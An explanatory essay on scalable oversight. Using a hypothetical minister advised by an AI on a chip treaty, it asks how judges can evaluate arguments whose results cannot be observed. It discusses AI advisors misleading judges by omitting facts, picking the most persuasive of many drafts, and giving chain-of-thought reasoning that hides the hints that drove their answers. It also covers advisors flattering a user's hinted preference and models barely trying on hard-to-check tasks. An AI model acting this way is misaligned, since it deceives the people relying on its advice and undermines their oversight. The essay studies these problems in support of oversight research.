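# Judging an AI's Arguments When the Results of Its Advice Cannot Be Observed

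## What does it mean to judge an argument instead of its conclusion?

People usually find out whether advice was good by following it and seeing what happens. This does not work for strategic advice, which is a recommendation about a large, long-range or one-off choice whose alternatives nobody will ever try. When an AI system gives such advice, the recipient has little to evaluate it by except the reasons that come with it. AI safety researchers study this situation as part of scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more or reason better than their supervisors. Here, the advisor is the system that recommends and argues, and the judge is the person or model that reads the arguments and decides what to accept.

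Suppose a government must decide by the end of the month whether to sign a ten-year treaty to pool its research on advanced chips with a larger neighbour. Both countries would also give up the right to restrict chip exports to each other. The minister in charge asks an AI system, which recommends signing. It argues that the domestic industry is four years behind and will not close the gap alone, that the neighbour has kept its earlier agreements and so is a reliable partner, and that a country in this position gains more from sharing research than from protecting its own. The minister is not a chip engineer and could not have written the analysis herself.

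### Why the result cannot serve as a check

The treaty's effects will take most of the ten years to appear, and the minister has to decide this month. Developers who want to train better advisors face the same delay. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that people can eventually check whether a business strategy made money, but that training an AI system on such distant signals takes a long time and yields few data points.

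Waiting to see how the treaty turns out would not help the minister much, because there is only one treaty. Suppose that a good advisor's treaty recommendations turn out well 70 percent of the time and a poor advisor's 50 percent, and that she initially thinks she is equally likely to have either. One success would raise the probability that her advisor is the good one from 50 percent to about 58 percent. She would need about 36 comparable treaties before a good advisor's record would typically raise it to 95 percent.

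The minister also cannot observe the counterfactual, which is what would have happened under the other choice. If the domestic chip industry grows by 4 percent a year under the treaty, the minister still needs to know how fast it would have grown without one. Economists face a similar problem. Carlsmith notes that they often cannot run controlled experiments and have to fit curves to whatever data exist. Comparing countries that signed such treaties with countries that did not would help a little, but countries choose whether to sign, often for reasons that also affect their industries.

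Part of the recommendation may depend on values rather than facts. Signing might make the country richer but also more dependent on its neighbour, and forecasts cannot settle how much dependence a point of growth is worth, so two ministers who agreed on every prediction could still decide differently. If the advisor weights growth heavily without saying so, the judge can easily mistake that value judgment for a forecast.

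### Is checking easier than producing?

Even if nobody can test an AI's advice by its results, people may be able to check it, and checking may take less skill than writing. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, made this case in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). Alignment research is the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Leike wanted AI systems to produce much of this research and people to evaluate it, relying on the principle that evaluation is easier than generation.

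He supported this with several examples. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which means roughly that computers can quickly check solutions to some problems but cannot quickly find them. Spectators can tell who is ahead in a game they could never play at that level, and buyers can compare smartphones they could not build. For research itself, he cited an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in which reviewing committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77 percent of the time. He estimated that writing such a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing it about 12.

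The 77 percent agreement should be compared with chance. If committees accept about a quarter of papers, two that chose at random would agree a little over 62 percent of the time. Two committees can also agree without being accurate, since both may favor the same kind of flawed paper.

Checkers can also get help from another model. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a 2023 talk, Leike described a model that writes an entire code base, too large for people to search reliably for subtle bugs. If a second model points to a possible bug, a person can confirm it far more easily than find it alone.

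John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, denies that checking is generally easier than producing. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so P ≠ NP implies only that checking is easier than producing among problems already selected for easy checking. His counterexample is writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. Anyone can write one, but no procedure can determine for every program whether it halts.

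Defenders of the principle reasonably reply that a judge can reject what she cannot check. If she cannot see whether a program halts, she can ask for a plainer one, and the minister can likewise return an argument she cannot follow. Wentworth's deeper worry is about adversaries. A producer who wants to deceive the checker will look for a program that seems plain but is not, and reviewing papers is easier than writing them partly because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error. Defenders answer that a meaningful chance of catching fraud is enough to make delegation worthwhile. That is plausible for routine work, where an employer who catches one false invoice in five will soon find the culprit, but a minister who signs one treaty benefits much less from a one-in-five chance of spotting the flaw.

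In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traces much of his disagreement with Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who first proposed AI debate, to Christiano's belief that checking solutions is generally easy. If it is, people can delegate hard problems; otherwise, they can delegate only the properties they know how to check, which may leave out some that matter. Supporters of Christiano's view object that the principle is only that checking a solution is easier than producing one. A hidden fault in a refrigerator counts against it only if building a better refrigerator would be easier than noticing the fault. That seems logically right, but it doesn't help the minister much, because checking the case for the treaty can be easier for her than writing it and still be beyond her.

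Tasks differ widely in how hard they are to check compared with how hard they are to do. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives examples from across the range. A sudoku takes time to solve and almost none to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. A new diet takes one sentence to propose and years to verify. The treaty is even harder to verify than the diet, because researchers can at least compare many people who follow a diet with others who don't.

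Most of Leike's everyday examples also depend on results that arrive sooner or later, such as the end of a match, a phone's battery life or an employee's work. He also mentions nutritional supplements, which buyers mostly cannot judge, and says such markets are often flooded with low-quality goods. Advice about treaties looks more like supplements than like phones. Leike left open how much easier it still is to evaluate work than to produce it when there is no feedback from the real world. His test case was code that nobody may run until a reviewer has cleared it. If the code might contain a deliberately hidden flaw, he thought, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw. With ordinary code, someone who alleges a security hole can at least prove it by breaking in, but the minister's critics cannot run the treaty to show her what is wrong with it.

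The gap has remained since then. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike, by then at Anthropic, reported that his colleagues had not made much progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", which lack a crisp standard of success, despite working on them for a good part of 2025. He was more optimistic than ever about automating alignment research, but largely because researchers had found ways to measure progress in many of its areas. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) gives one practitioner's impression, consistent with Leike's report, that AI systems barely seem to try on conceptual and writing tasks that are very hard to check.

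### Falling back on the reasoning

We can examine an argument even when we cannot observe the result of acting on it. Ought, a research organisation that built AI tools for reasoning, based an approach to AI development on this idea in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. Developers train an outcome-based system on final results. In a process-based system, people break the task into steps they can understand and supervise those steps directly. Ought recommended process-based systems for tasks without accessible outcomes, such as long-range forecasting, policy decisions and theoretical research. It also expected these systems to be safer, since a system that never trains on an outcome measure does not learn to game it.

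Supervising the process removes one target for gaming, but the judge's approval becomes another. A commenter on Leike's earlier essay *A minimal viable product for alignment* objected that selecting for research strategies that look promising to a human reviewer also selects for strategies that fool the reviewer.

Some evidence supports judging the argument in fields where people can check the results. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* compared feedback on each step of a model's reasoning with feedback on the final result alone. Step-by-step feedback led to significantly better performance, even when the researchers scored the model by its final answers. But these were mathematics problems, where each step is either valid or not and the correct answer is known. Carlsmith distinguishes fields where experiments or formal proof constrain opinion from fields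 where evaluators must rely on "just thinking about it", such as philosophy, futurism and some political debate. People have a much weaker record of reaching agreement in the second kind of field, which is mostly where the treaty question belongs.

### What a judge can assess

Judging an argument involves at least four different assessments, and the minister could do well at some of them and badly at others.

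She can check whether the steps follow, though they can follow even if every premise is false. If the industry is behind, the partner is reliable, and countries in that position gain from sharing, then her country gains from sharing. She can see this without knowing anything about chips. She can also see that the step from "has kept earlier agreements" to "is reliable" is reasonable but not proof.

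Whether the premises are true is a separate question, and the minister cannot settle it by reading more closely. To learn whether the industry is four years behind, the minister needs engineers, trade data, or trust in somebody who has them. Checking premises takes a lot of work, and Wei observes that fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it.

An argument may also leave out something relevant. Suppose an annex lets either country withdraw on six months' notice after the third year, and the advisor's text doesn't mention it. The neighbour has kept every earlier agreement, but none of those let it leave so easily and take the research with it. One more fact like this can overturn the argument for the treaty, which makes its conclusion likely at best. By contrast, a conclusion that a mathematical proof derives from true premises stays true whatever else one learns.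 Omissions are hard to catch because no sentence in the text is wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), drawing on experiments by Julian Michael and colleagues in which people questioned a single advisor, attributes many of the judges' errors to advisors that obscured the relevant evidence.

Finally, the text may or may not convince her, which depends on her as much as on the text. A confident tone can persuade her, and so can agreement with what she already thought. Being convincing also differs from seeming well argued. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) recorded which side language models favoured on moral dilemmas and contested opinions, then had the models argue about them. The models persuaded an AI judge more often when they argued for the side they had favoured. But when a different AI judge compared arguments in pairs, it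 rated those against the model's own earlier position as better, particularly in clarity and relevance. Human readers might not show the same pattern.

How much a convincing text should sway a judge also depends on who wrote it. Carlsmith imagines a murder suspect with a detailed and consistent alibi. The detail counts in the suspect's favour because an ordinary man would struggle to invent it, but it would count for little if he were a superintelligence. Working out when a convincing argument is evidence for its conclusion takes some probability theory.

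### Why experiments use questions with known answers

To measure a judge's accuracy, an experimenter needs ground truth, the known correct answers against which to score the judge's decisions. Persuasiveness is how often an advisor's arguments lead the judge to accept its position, whether that position is true or false. An experimenter can measure persuasiveness on any question, but without ground truth cannot tell which accepted positions were true. Carro and colleagues ran into this limit with their moral and opinion questions. They could report each debater's win rate, the share of contests in which the judge picked its side, but not the judge's accuracy.

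Two set-ups recur in this research. In consultancy, one advisor argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge questions it before deciding whether to accept the answer. Experimenters commonly assign the advisor the wrong answer half the time. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, or one attacks the other's answer, and a judge decides. To assign a system the false side in either set-up, an experimenter has to know which side is false. Some researchers also use "debate" for groups of models that discuss a question and then vote, but *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) sets that method aside as different.

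The experimenter must also keep the answer from the judge, who could otherwise decide without the arguments. Some researchers let the debaters read a text that the judge cannot see. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose obscure subjects instead. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, covering ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. One pair concerns American policy on supersonic aviation in the 1970s. The true statement is that the policy constrained an existing market, and the false one is that it amounted to exploratory research. A participant who knows no aviation history is in roughly the same position as the minister, except that the researchers can look up whether the participant was right.

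Researchers also favor questions with answer keys because they are easy to score, which matters when a study needs thousands of judgments. Wei notes that virtually all the popular AI benchmarks of the past decade have answers that everyone accepts and that a computer can verify in seconds. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Sandra Wachter, who studies ethics and law at the Oxford Internet Institute, objects that early debate experiments used questions with clearly right or wrong answers, while many real questions are complicated or grey. The treaty question is one of these, and nobody can look up whether the experimental findings apply to it.

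## When is a convincing argument evidence that its conclusion is true?

A convincing argument is evidence for its conclusion if the advisor is more likely to produce one when the conclusion is true than when it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the size of the effect. Let t be the chance that the advisor produces an argument that convinces the judge if its conclusion is true, and f the chance if its conclusion is false. The judge starts with prior odds, which are the probability that the conclusion is true divided by the probability that it is false. A convincing argument multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, t/f:

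odds after the argument = odds before it × t/f

If the minister thinks the recommendation to sign the treaty is as likely to be right as wrong, her odds are 1 to 1. Suppose her advisor convinces her 90 percent of the time when it is right and 30 percent of the time when it is wrong. The ratio of those rates is 3, so once she is convinced, her odds become 3 to 1, a probability of 75 percent. A more eloquent advisor might convince her 99 percent of the time when it is right and 90 percent when it is wrong. The ratio is now 1.1, and her probability rises only to about 52 percent, though she may feel just as convinced.

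She learns much more when the eloquent advisor fails to convince her. This happens 1 percent of the time when it is right and 10 percent when it is wrong, so an unconvincing argument from it should lower her confidence from 50 percent to about 9 percent. Her final confidence also depends on where she starts. If she had started at 10 percent, a convincing argument from even the first advisor would have raised her only to 25 percent.

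The chances t and f are the advisor's persuasiveness for true and for false positions, and its truth advantage is the gap between them. The gap alone does not determine the ratio t/f. An advisor with chances of 0.10 and 0.01 has the same nine-point gap as one with 0.99 and 0.90, but the first has a ratio of 10 and the second a ratio of 1.1. The ratio also depends on the reader. The same advisor has a much lower f with an engineer who catches most false claims about chips than with the minister. For the treaty, the minister has to guess both chances.

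### Picking the best of many drafts

An advisor can write several arguments and show only one. Suppose each draft has a 30 percent chance of convincing the minister if the conclusion is true and a 10 percent chance if it is false. A draft is then three times as likely to convince her if the conclusion is true, so if the advisor wrote only one draft and it convinced her, it would raise the probability she assigns to the conclusion from 50 percent to 75 percent.

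If the advisor instead writes 16 drafts and shows her the one most likely to convince her, it fails to convince her only if all 16 would have failed. For a true conclusion, that chance is 0.7 to the 16th power, or about 0.003, so t becomes 0.997. For a false conclusion, it is 0.9 to the 16th power, or about 0.185, so f becomes 0.815. The ratio of t to f drops to 1.22 and her probability to 55 percent.

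| Drafts written | t | f | Ratio | Probability after a convincing argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 3.00 | 75% |
| 4 | 0.760 | 0.344 | 2.21 | 69% |
| 16 | 0.997 | 0.815 | 1.22 | 55% |
| 64 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.00 | 50% |

The minister reads one persuasive text in every row and cannot tell from it how many drafts the advisor threw away. Training the advisor on the approval of judges like her has a similar effect to selecting from 16 drafts, because the advisor learns to write the draft she would have picked.

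The calculation assumes that the drafts succeed or fail independently. If all 16 are near copies, choosing among them changes nothing and the ratio stays at 3. Selection can help the judge if many false conclusions have no convincing argument. Suppose one false conclusion in ten has an argument that always convinces her and the other nine have none, however many drafts the advisor writes. Then f stays at 0.1 while t rises to 0.997, and a convincing argument raises her confidence in the conclusion to 91 percent. Much of the disagreement over whether more capable advisors will be easier or harder to judge is about whether writing more drafts would eventually produce a convincing argument for most false conclusions, or whether most have no such argument.

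It also assumes that the judge's standards stay fixed. A minister who knows about the 16 drafts can become harder to please. Suppose she cuts the chance that a single draft convinces her to a tenth of what it was, to 0.03 for a true conclusion and 0.01 for a false one. The best of 16 drafts then convinces her with chance 0.39 if the conclusion is true and 0.15 if it is false, and her probability that it is true after a convincing argument recovers to 72 percent. But she now turns down most true conclusions as well, and the advisor can respond by writing 160 drafts, which brings her probability back to 55 percent.

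### Ignoring arguments one cannot assess

When t equals f, the ratio is 1 and the judge should keep her prior, however good the argument sounds. The blogger Scott Alexander made this a general policy in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory, and found it obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals just as obviously correct, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. When he read other unorthodox historians, several seemed to have practically proved their theories, but the theories contradicted one another. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe the archaeology professors.

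Alexander had in effect estimated f without knowing any of the right answers. If four incompatible theories all convince a reader, at least three of them are false. The minister can run a simple version of this test by asking a fresh copy of her advisor for the best case against signing. If that convinces her too, at least one of the two arguments has convinced her of something false, and she should give less weight to how convincing she found the first.

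Refusing to update at all is right only if the ratio is exactly 1. A minister who ignored the advisor with chances of 0.9 and 0.3 would discard good evidence. Alexander trusts his own reasoning on most subjects and reserves the policy mainly for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He also grants that only people who never learn this helplessness can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong.

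The policy also requires a prior worth keeping. Alexander could adopt the prior of archaeologists, who have studied the Near East for generations. Nobody has studied this treaty for that long, and if the minister defers to the economists who seem most trustworthy, she still has to decide which ones those are.

### Choosing between experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked in *Experts* (2001) how a novice can justifiably trust one of two rival experts over the other. The philosopher John Hardwig had described such trust as necessarily blind. Goldman thought a novice could sometimes do better than trust blindly by considering the experts' arguments, whether other experts agree with them, their credentials and other appraisals of their expertise, their interests, and their track records.

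Goldman distinguished two ways in which an expert's argument can justify belief. In one, direct justification, the listener is justified in believing the premises and can see that they strongly support the conclusion. This is hard for novices because many premises are esoteric, Goldman's term for claims that only people inside the field can check. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* also calls it extremely unpromising for novices to assess the disputed issue for themselves, since the experts' training gives them a large advantage.

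A novice can gain indirect justification for believing a conclusion by seeing which expert argues better. Suppose one expert rebuts every point her opponent makes, but the opponent answers none of hers. A novice who cannot judge any of the rebuttals can still infer that the first expert probably knows more, and so is probably right. Goldman took this seriously as a fallible sign of expertise. He was much warier of quick, smooth delivery, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can have it without knowing more.

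In the indirect inference, a novice takes an advisor's performance as evidence of expertise, and the expertise as evidence that the conclusion is true. Both steps are weaker when the advisor is an AI. Language models write fluently about almost any subject, so fluency is little evidence that a model knows the subject. If two copies of one model argue opposite sides, they have the same expertise, so a better performance by one suggests at most that its side was easier to defend. The second step assumes that an expert chose her conclusion because of what she knows. This assumption fails when an experimenter assigns an advisor the false answer, and the advisor's expertise then makes it better at misleading the novice.

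Goldman used likelihood ratios to show that a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if she is more likely to agree with the first when he is right than when he is wrong. A guru's followers add none, because they would repeat whatever he believed. Someone who follows him only 40 percent of the time also adds none if she is as likely to follow him when he is wrong as when he is right. The minister therefore gains little by putting the question to ten copies of her AI advisor, which will probably share its mistakes. A different model could add evidence if it had examined the first one's reasons and looked for objections.

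On interests, Goldman cited a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations, 38 percent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have sponsored studies of better drugs, so the figures do not prove bias. But if 95 percent of reports are favourable, a reader learns little from a favourable one. If she initially gave a drug a 50 percent chance of being good, a favourable report would raise that only to about 53 percent, even if every good drug received one. An advisor that recommends whatever the minister already seems to favour is uninformative for the same reason.

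Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence of expertise. Ordinary people in 2000 could not tell whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to check. An astronomer who repeatedly gets such predictions right shows expertise that even a novice can recognise. Strategic advice rarely produces such a record, so the minister has to rely mostly on the kinds of evidence Goldman considered weaker.

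### When competition brings out the truth

Good arguers can mislead by omitting facts, and economists have studied when a rival will supply them. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined the belief that competition among parties trying to influence a decision brings out all the relevant information. They assumed the information was verifiable, so a party could withhold a fact but not successfully misstate it.

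A sophisticated and well-informed judge may not need competition. In the treaty example, suppose the minister knows that the advisor wants her to sign and has read the annex on early withdrawal. She also knows that the annex lets either country leave after three years, after five years or never, but not which. The earlier the neighbour can leave, the worse the treaty is for her. If withdrawal were impossible, the advisor would show her the annex, so if the advisor doesn't, she can infer that the answer is three or five years. If the answer were five, the advisor would show her that too, to keep her from suspecting three. She can therefore conclude from the advisor's silence that the answer is three years, without seeing the annex.

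The minister can reason this way only if she knows that the annex exists and which way the advisor leans. Milgrom and Roberts found that when the judge is less sophisticated or less informed, competition between interested parties does not generally fix the problem. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even eliminate the judge's need for prior knowledge and strategic skill. Gentzkow and Kamenica, who extended this work, summarise the condition as requiring that some party wants the truth known, whatever it is. A second advisor who wanted the minister not to sign would show her the annex, even if she had never heard of it.

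AI debate is designed to create this opposition, since only one side can win. Two advisors that both seek the minister's approval have no such built-in opposition, so both may leave out the annex if she negotiated it herself and dislikes hearing about it.

Verifiability is harder to arrange. Vaccari (2023) notes that a judge can rely on well-informed opponents when the difficulty or penalty of misreporting is enough to deter it. An advisor can produce the annex, but it cannot produce a document proving that the domestic industry will stay four years behind. A language model can also write a false estimate as easily as a true one, so the minister may face two confident estimates and have no way to choose between them.

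*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) showed that extra advisors can leave a judge worse off when disclosing verifiable information is burdensome, because each advisor may disclose less when it expects the others to disclose more. Under some conditions, the reverse holds when the burden falls on hiding or falsifying information, and one advisor's candour encourages another's. A government that wants to learn from competing advisors should therefore make documents easy to produce and hard to conceal.

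### Proof and testimony

If the judge can check a proof completely, it does not matter who wrote it. Nobody can write a valid proof of a false statement, so for a judge who never makes a mistake, f (the probability that she accepts an argument for a false conclusion) is zero, however many drafts a dishonest advisor writes. Real judges make mistakes. One who misses a flaw once in 10,000 attempts can still rely on the best of 16 drafts, since f rises only to about 0.0016. But if the advisor searched through 10,000 drafts for one that would get past her, and her mistakes were independent, f would reach 0.63.

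Goldman describes a stranger in the street who makes an advanced mathematical claim. A listener has more reason to believe the claim if it comes from a mathematics professor than from a nine-year-old child. But if the child gave a proof that the listener could check, the child's age would no longer matter.

If an argument depends on even one unchecked premise, the reliability of its source still matters. The minister might confirm that the neighbour kept its past agreements and that each step of the argument follows, but still take the four-year gap on the advisor's word. If the argument needs that premise, she is relying on testimony, and careful logic elsewhere doesn't make the premise more likely to be true. Small doubts also add up. If an argument needs ten unchecked premises, each independently 95 percent likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60 percent.

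Some philosophers, including Tyler Burge and Richard Foley, hold that a person's bare assertion gives a listener some reason to believe it. Goldman replied that, even if they are right, what the listener learns about the speaker can matter enormously. Someone sitting in a parked car with his eyes closed may reasonably believe a voice describing the passing traffic, until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is blindfolded. The descriptions have not changed, but he now knows that the speaker was not looking at the cars.

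### The argument shown and the process behind it

An AI advisor's written reasons can also fail to match what produced its recommendation. It might recommend signing because the minister hinted in her question that she wanted to sign, and then write a page about chips and research. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the process that led to the answer. An unfaithful argument can still be sound, and if the minister can check all of it, the unfaithfulness does her no harm. For any part she takes on trust, the process matters a great deal, because an advisor that follows her hints would recommend signing whether or not it was wise.

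In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested whether a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, acknowledges what influenced the answer. They put hints into multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that, in their study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. When reinforcement learning, which is training with rewards, led models to exploit hints more often, they acknowledged doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

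Those models are now old, and later results vary widely. Young gave 12 openly available models hints towards wrong answers. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged the hint between 39.7 and 89.9 percent of the time, depending on the model. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8 percent, almost double the earlier figure, but Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgment, and the model may have changed. The models were least likely to acknowledge a hint that they had previously given the same answer, doing so in 35.5 percent of cases.

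By a rough keyword count, Young found that models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5 percent of their chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of their final answers. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, mentioned the hint in 93 percent of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. A minister who reads only the final recommendation would miss most of these acknowledgments.

Such gaps also appear without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for inconsistencies in models' answers to ordinary test questions, such as giving the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifying it differently each time. Reasoning models were more faithful than other models, but not entirely so.

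Even a readable chain of thought may not show which steps mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted small models 50 times at each step of their solutions to mathematics problems and recorded how often they reached the same final answer. In one solution, two similar-looking sentences each began to recheck the work. The first made no difference, but the second raised the chance of reaching that answer from about 52 to 94 percent. AI judges that read the text were far from reliable at picking out the important steps. When the smallest model was allowed to reason at length, its results improved mainly because the share of solutions already likely to succeed before the first written step rose from 24 to 61 percent.

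In 2026 researchers still disagree about whether more capable models explain themselves more faithfully. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models how to edit an input so that their own answer would change, then made the edit and checked whether it did. Larger models succeeded much more often. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) warns that as models improve, their explanations may become more plausible without becoming more faithful. Young found almost no relation between model size and acknowledgment. These studies measure different things, and nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the validity of the indirect measures as an open problem.

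A judge can at least test a stated reason by changing the fact it cites. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) did this with small models that chose among short profiles. One model's stated reason for rejecting a film was that its profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence with the director's date of death, the model chose that film, but adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length did not change its choice. The minister could likewise tell her advisor that the industry is only one year behind and see whether it still recommends signing.

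Rastogi's overall results were mixed, however. In one group of three models, supplying the missing fact changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but the effect did not reappear in a second group. The clearest result was that irrelevant sentences changed the choice more often when Rastogi added them to the profile the model had criticised than to one it had never mentioned. If the advisor changes its recommendation after such a test, the minister should try an irrelevant change to the same sentence before concluding that the four-year gap was the advisor's real reason.

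## How well do people tell sound arguments from fluent wrong ones?

For about a century, psychologists have studied how people judge arguments, mostly using questions whose answers the experimenters knew. People look gullible in some of these experiments and judge fairly well in others, depending largely on what they can check.

### Believable conclusions

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983) tested whether people judge validity or just accept conclusions they already believe. Twenty-four students read short passages written like news articles and were asked whether a conclusion followed, assuming everything in the passage was true. Each student judged four arguments, one for each combination of validity and believability.

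In one argument, the premises are that no addictive things are cheap and that some cigarettes are cheap, and the conclusion is that some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, because the premises could be true even if every addictive thing were an expensive cigarette. Students accepted 92 percent of invalid arguments with believable conclusions like this one, but 8 percent of those with unbelievable conclusions, such as that some cigarettes are not addictive. Two further experiments gave similar results.

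| Share of arguments accepted | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (24 students) | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
| Experiment 2 (64 students) | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% |
| Experiment 3 (32 students) | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |

A student's approval was stronger evidence that an argument was valid when its conclusion was unbelievable. Students accepted valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions about 5 to 9 times as often as invalid ones. When the conclusions were believable, students in the first experiment accepted valid and invalid arguments equally often, so their approval was no evidence of validity. In the other two experiments, they accepted the valid ones about 1.3 and 1.4 times as often.

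The students may have checked the logic mainly when they doubted the conclusion. In the second experiment, the researchers recorded how 48 of the students explained their answers. Of the 29 who accepted a valid argument for an unbelievable conclusion, 24 mentioned both premises, compared with only one of the 19 who rejected it. Some may have decided first and found reasons afterwards, so these explanations are weak evidence of how they reasoned.

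Telling people to ignore their beliefs does not reliably help. In the third experiment, the instructions stressed that students should say yes only if the conclusion followed logically, but the students still accepted two-thirds of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions. *Debiasing by instruction* also reports that the bias persisted under such instructions, although an earlier experiment had found otherwise.

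Evans and colleagues thought people were more sensitive to logic when they disbelieved the conclusion. But a believable conclusion might lower how strong an argument has to feel before people accept it, without making it harder to tell valid arguments from invalid ones. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, reanalysed 22 studies with 993 participants. They found that believability made people more willing to accept arguments but did not generally change how well they told valid from invalid ones, though this varied between individuals.

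If a reader lowers her threshold for accepting arguments, her approval becomes less informative, even if she is as good as before at feeling the difference between valid and invalid ones. Suppose the felt strength of each kind follows a bell curve, and valid arguments feel one standard deviation stronger on average. With a threshold at which she accepts 10 percent of invalid arguments, she accepts about 39 percent of valid ones, a ratio of nearly 4. If she lowers it until she accepts 60 percent of invalid arguments, she accepts about 90 percent of valid ones, and the ratio falls to 1.5.

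These experiments do not measure the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that a judge accepts as right. The believable conclusions were true, so a student who accepted a bad argument for one still ended up with a true belief. Relying on prior beliefs is also reasonable when deciding whether a conclusion is true, though the students were not asked to decide that. But a minister who already favours the treaty may count her initial opinion twice, by finding a poor argument for it convincing because she likes the conclusion and then becoming more confident in the conclusion because the argument convinced her.

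### Easy reading, repetition and performance

People may also judge a statement true partly because it is easy to read. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", some of them false. Some statements appeared in blue or red, which are easy to read on a white background, and others in fainter colours such as yellow. Participants judged the fainter statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the clearer ones significantly more often.

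High colour contrast had only a small effect on how true people judged statements to be, about 0.13 standard deviations, and that effect may not be real. Aktepe and Heck ran two online studies modelled on a related experiment from 2008 (*Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, 2025). Participants read high-contrast statements faster but did not judge them truer. After combining their results with the published studies, they concluded that the effect may be less robust than researchers had thought.

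The evidence on repetition is much stronger. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*. People rated statements they had seen before as truer than new ones, by about 0.37 standard deviations after correction for small studies' tendency to report large effects. The effect varied a lot between studies. In earlier studies they review, it persisted when researchers paid participants for accuracy and even when participants had relevant knowledge, but explicitly labelling a statement false eliminated it. Repetition also did not reliably make extremely implausible statements seem truer.

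None of these participants had an argument to assess. Someone who has never heard of Osorno has almost no basis for judging a statement about it except a feeling, and a small shift in ratings does not show that ease of reading could make an attentive reader accept a detailed false argument. The feeling can even be useful, since participants in one experiment found statements they knew to be true easier to read than statements they knew to be false. But a good editor or a language model can make false statements as easy to read as true ones.

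The best-known study of style without substance is the "Dr. Fox" lecture. In 1973 Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly hypothesised that an impressive enough lecture could leave experienced students satisfied that they had learned something even when the content was meaningless (Knight, *The Dr. Fox Effect*). To test this, they gave an actor a distinguished but fictitious biography and had him lecture on mathematical game theory in medical education, using double talk, contradictions, false logic and irrelevant jokes. The 55 listeners, who included psychiatrists, psychologists and educators, generally found the lecture clear and stimulating, and none realised that it was nonsense.

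No comparison group heard a sensible lecture, so the study cannot show how much the actor's delivery raised the ratings. It also didn't test whether anyone came to believe something false, and it is hard to say what a listener could have believed after an hour of contradictions. *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited* (2014) reports that several new samples of students watched the original video and enjoyed the lecture, as the first audiences had, but when asked directly, they did not think they had learned from it.

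Discover's *Boys and girls, please open your textbooks to page 69* describes a follow-up experiment that did vary the content. In it, 207 students watched lectures that differed in how much content they had and how seductive the delivery was, then rated the lecture and took a 26-item test. Students gave higher ratings to lectures with more content when the delivery was dull, but content made no difference to the ratings when the delivery was seductive. Test scores rose with both more content and a more seductive delivery. Seductive delivery apparently helped students learn but made them worse at judging how much content a lecture had. A minister who says that a briefing was excellent may likewise be judging mostly its delivery.

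### Irrelevant neuroscience

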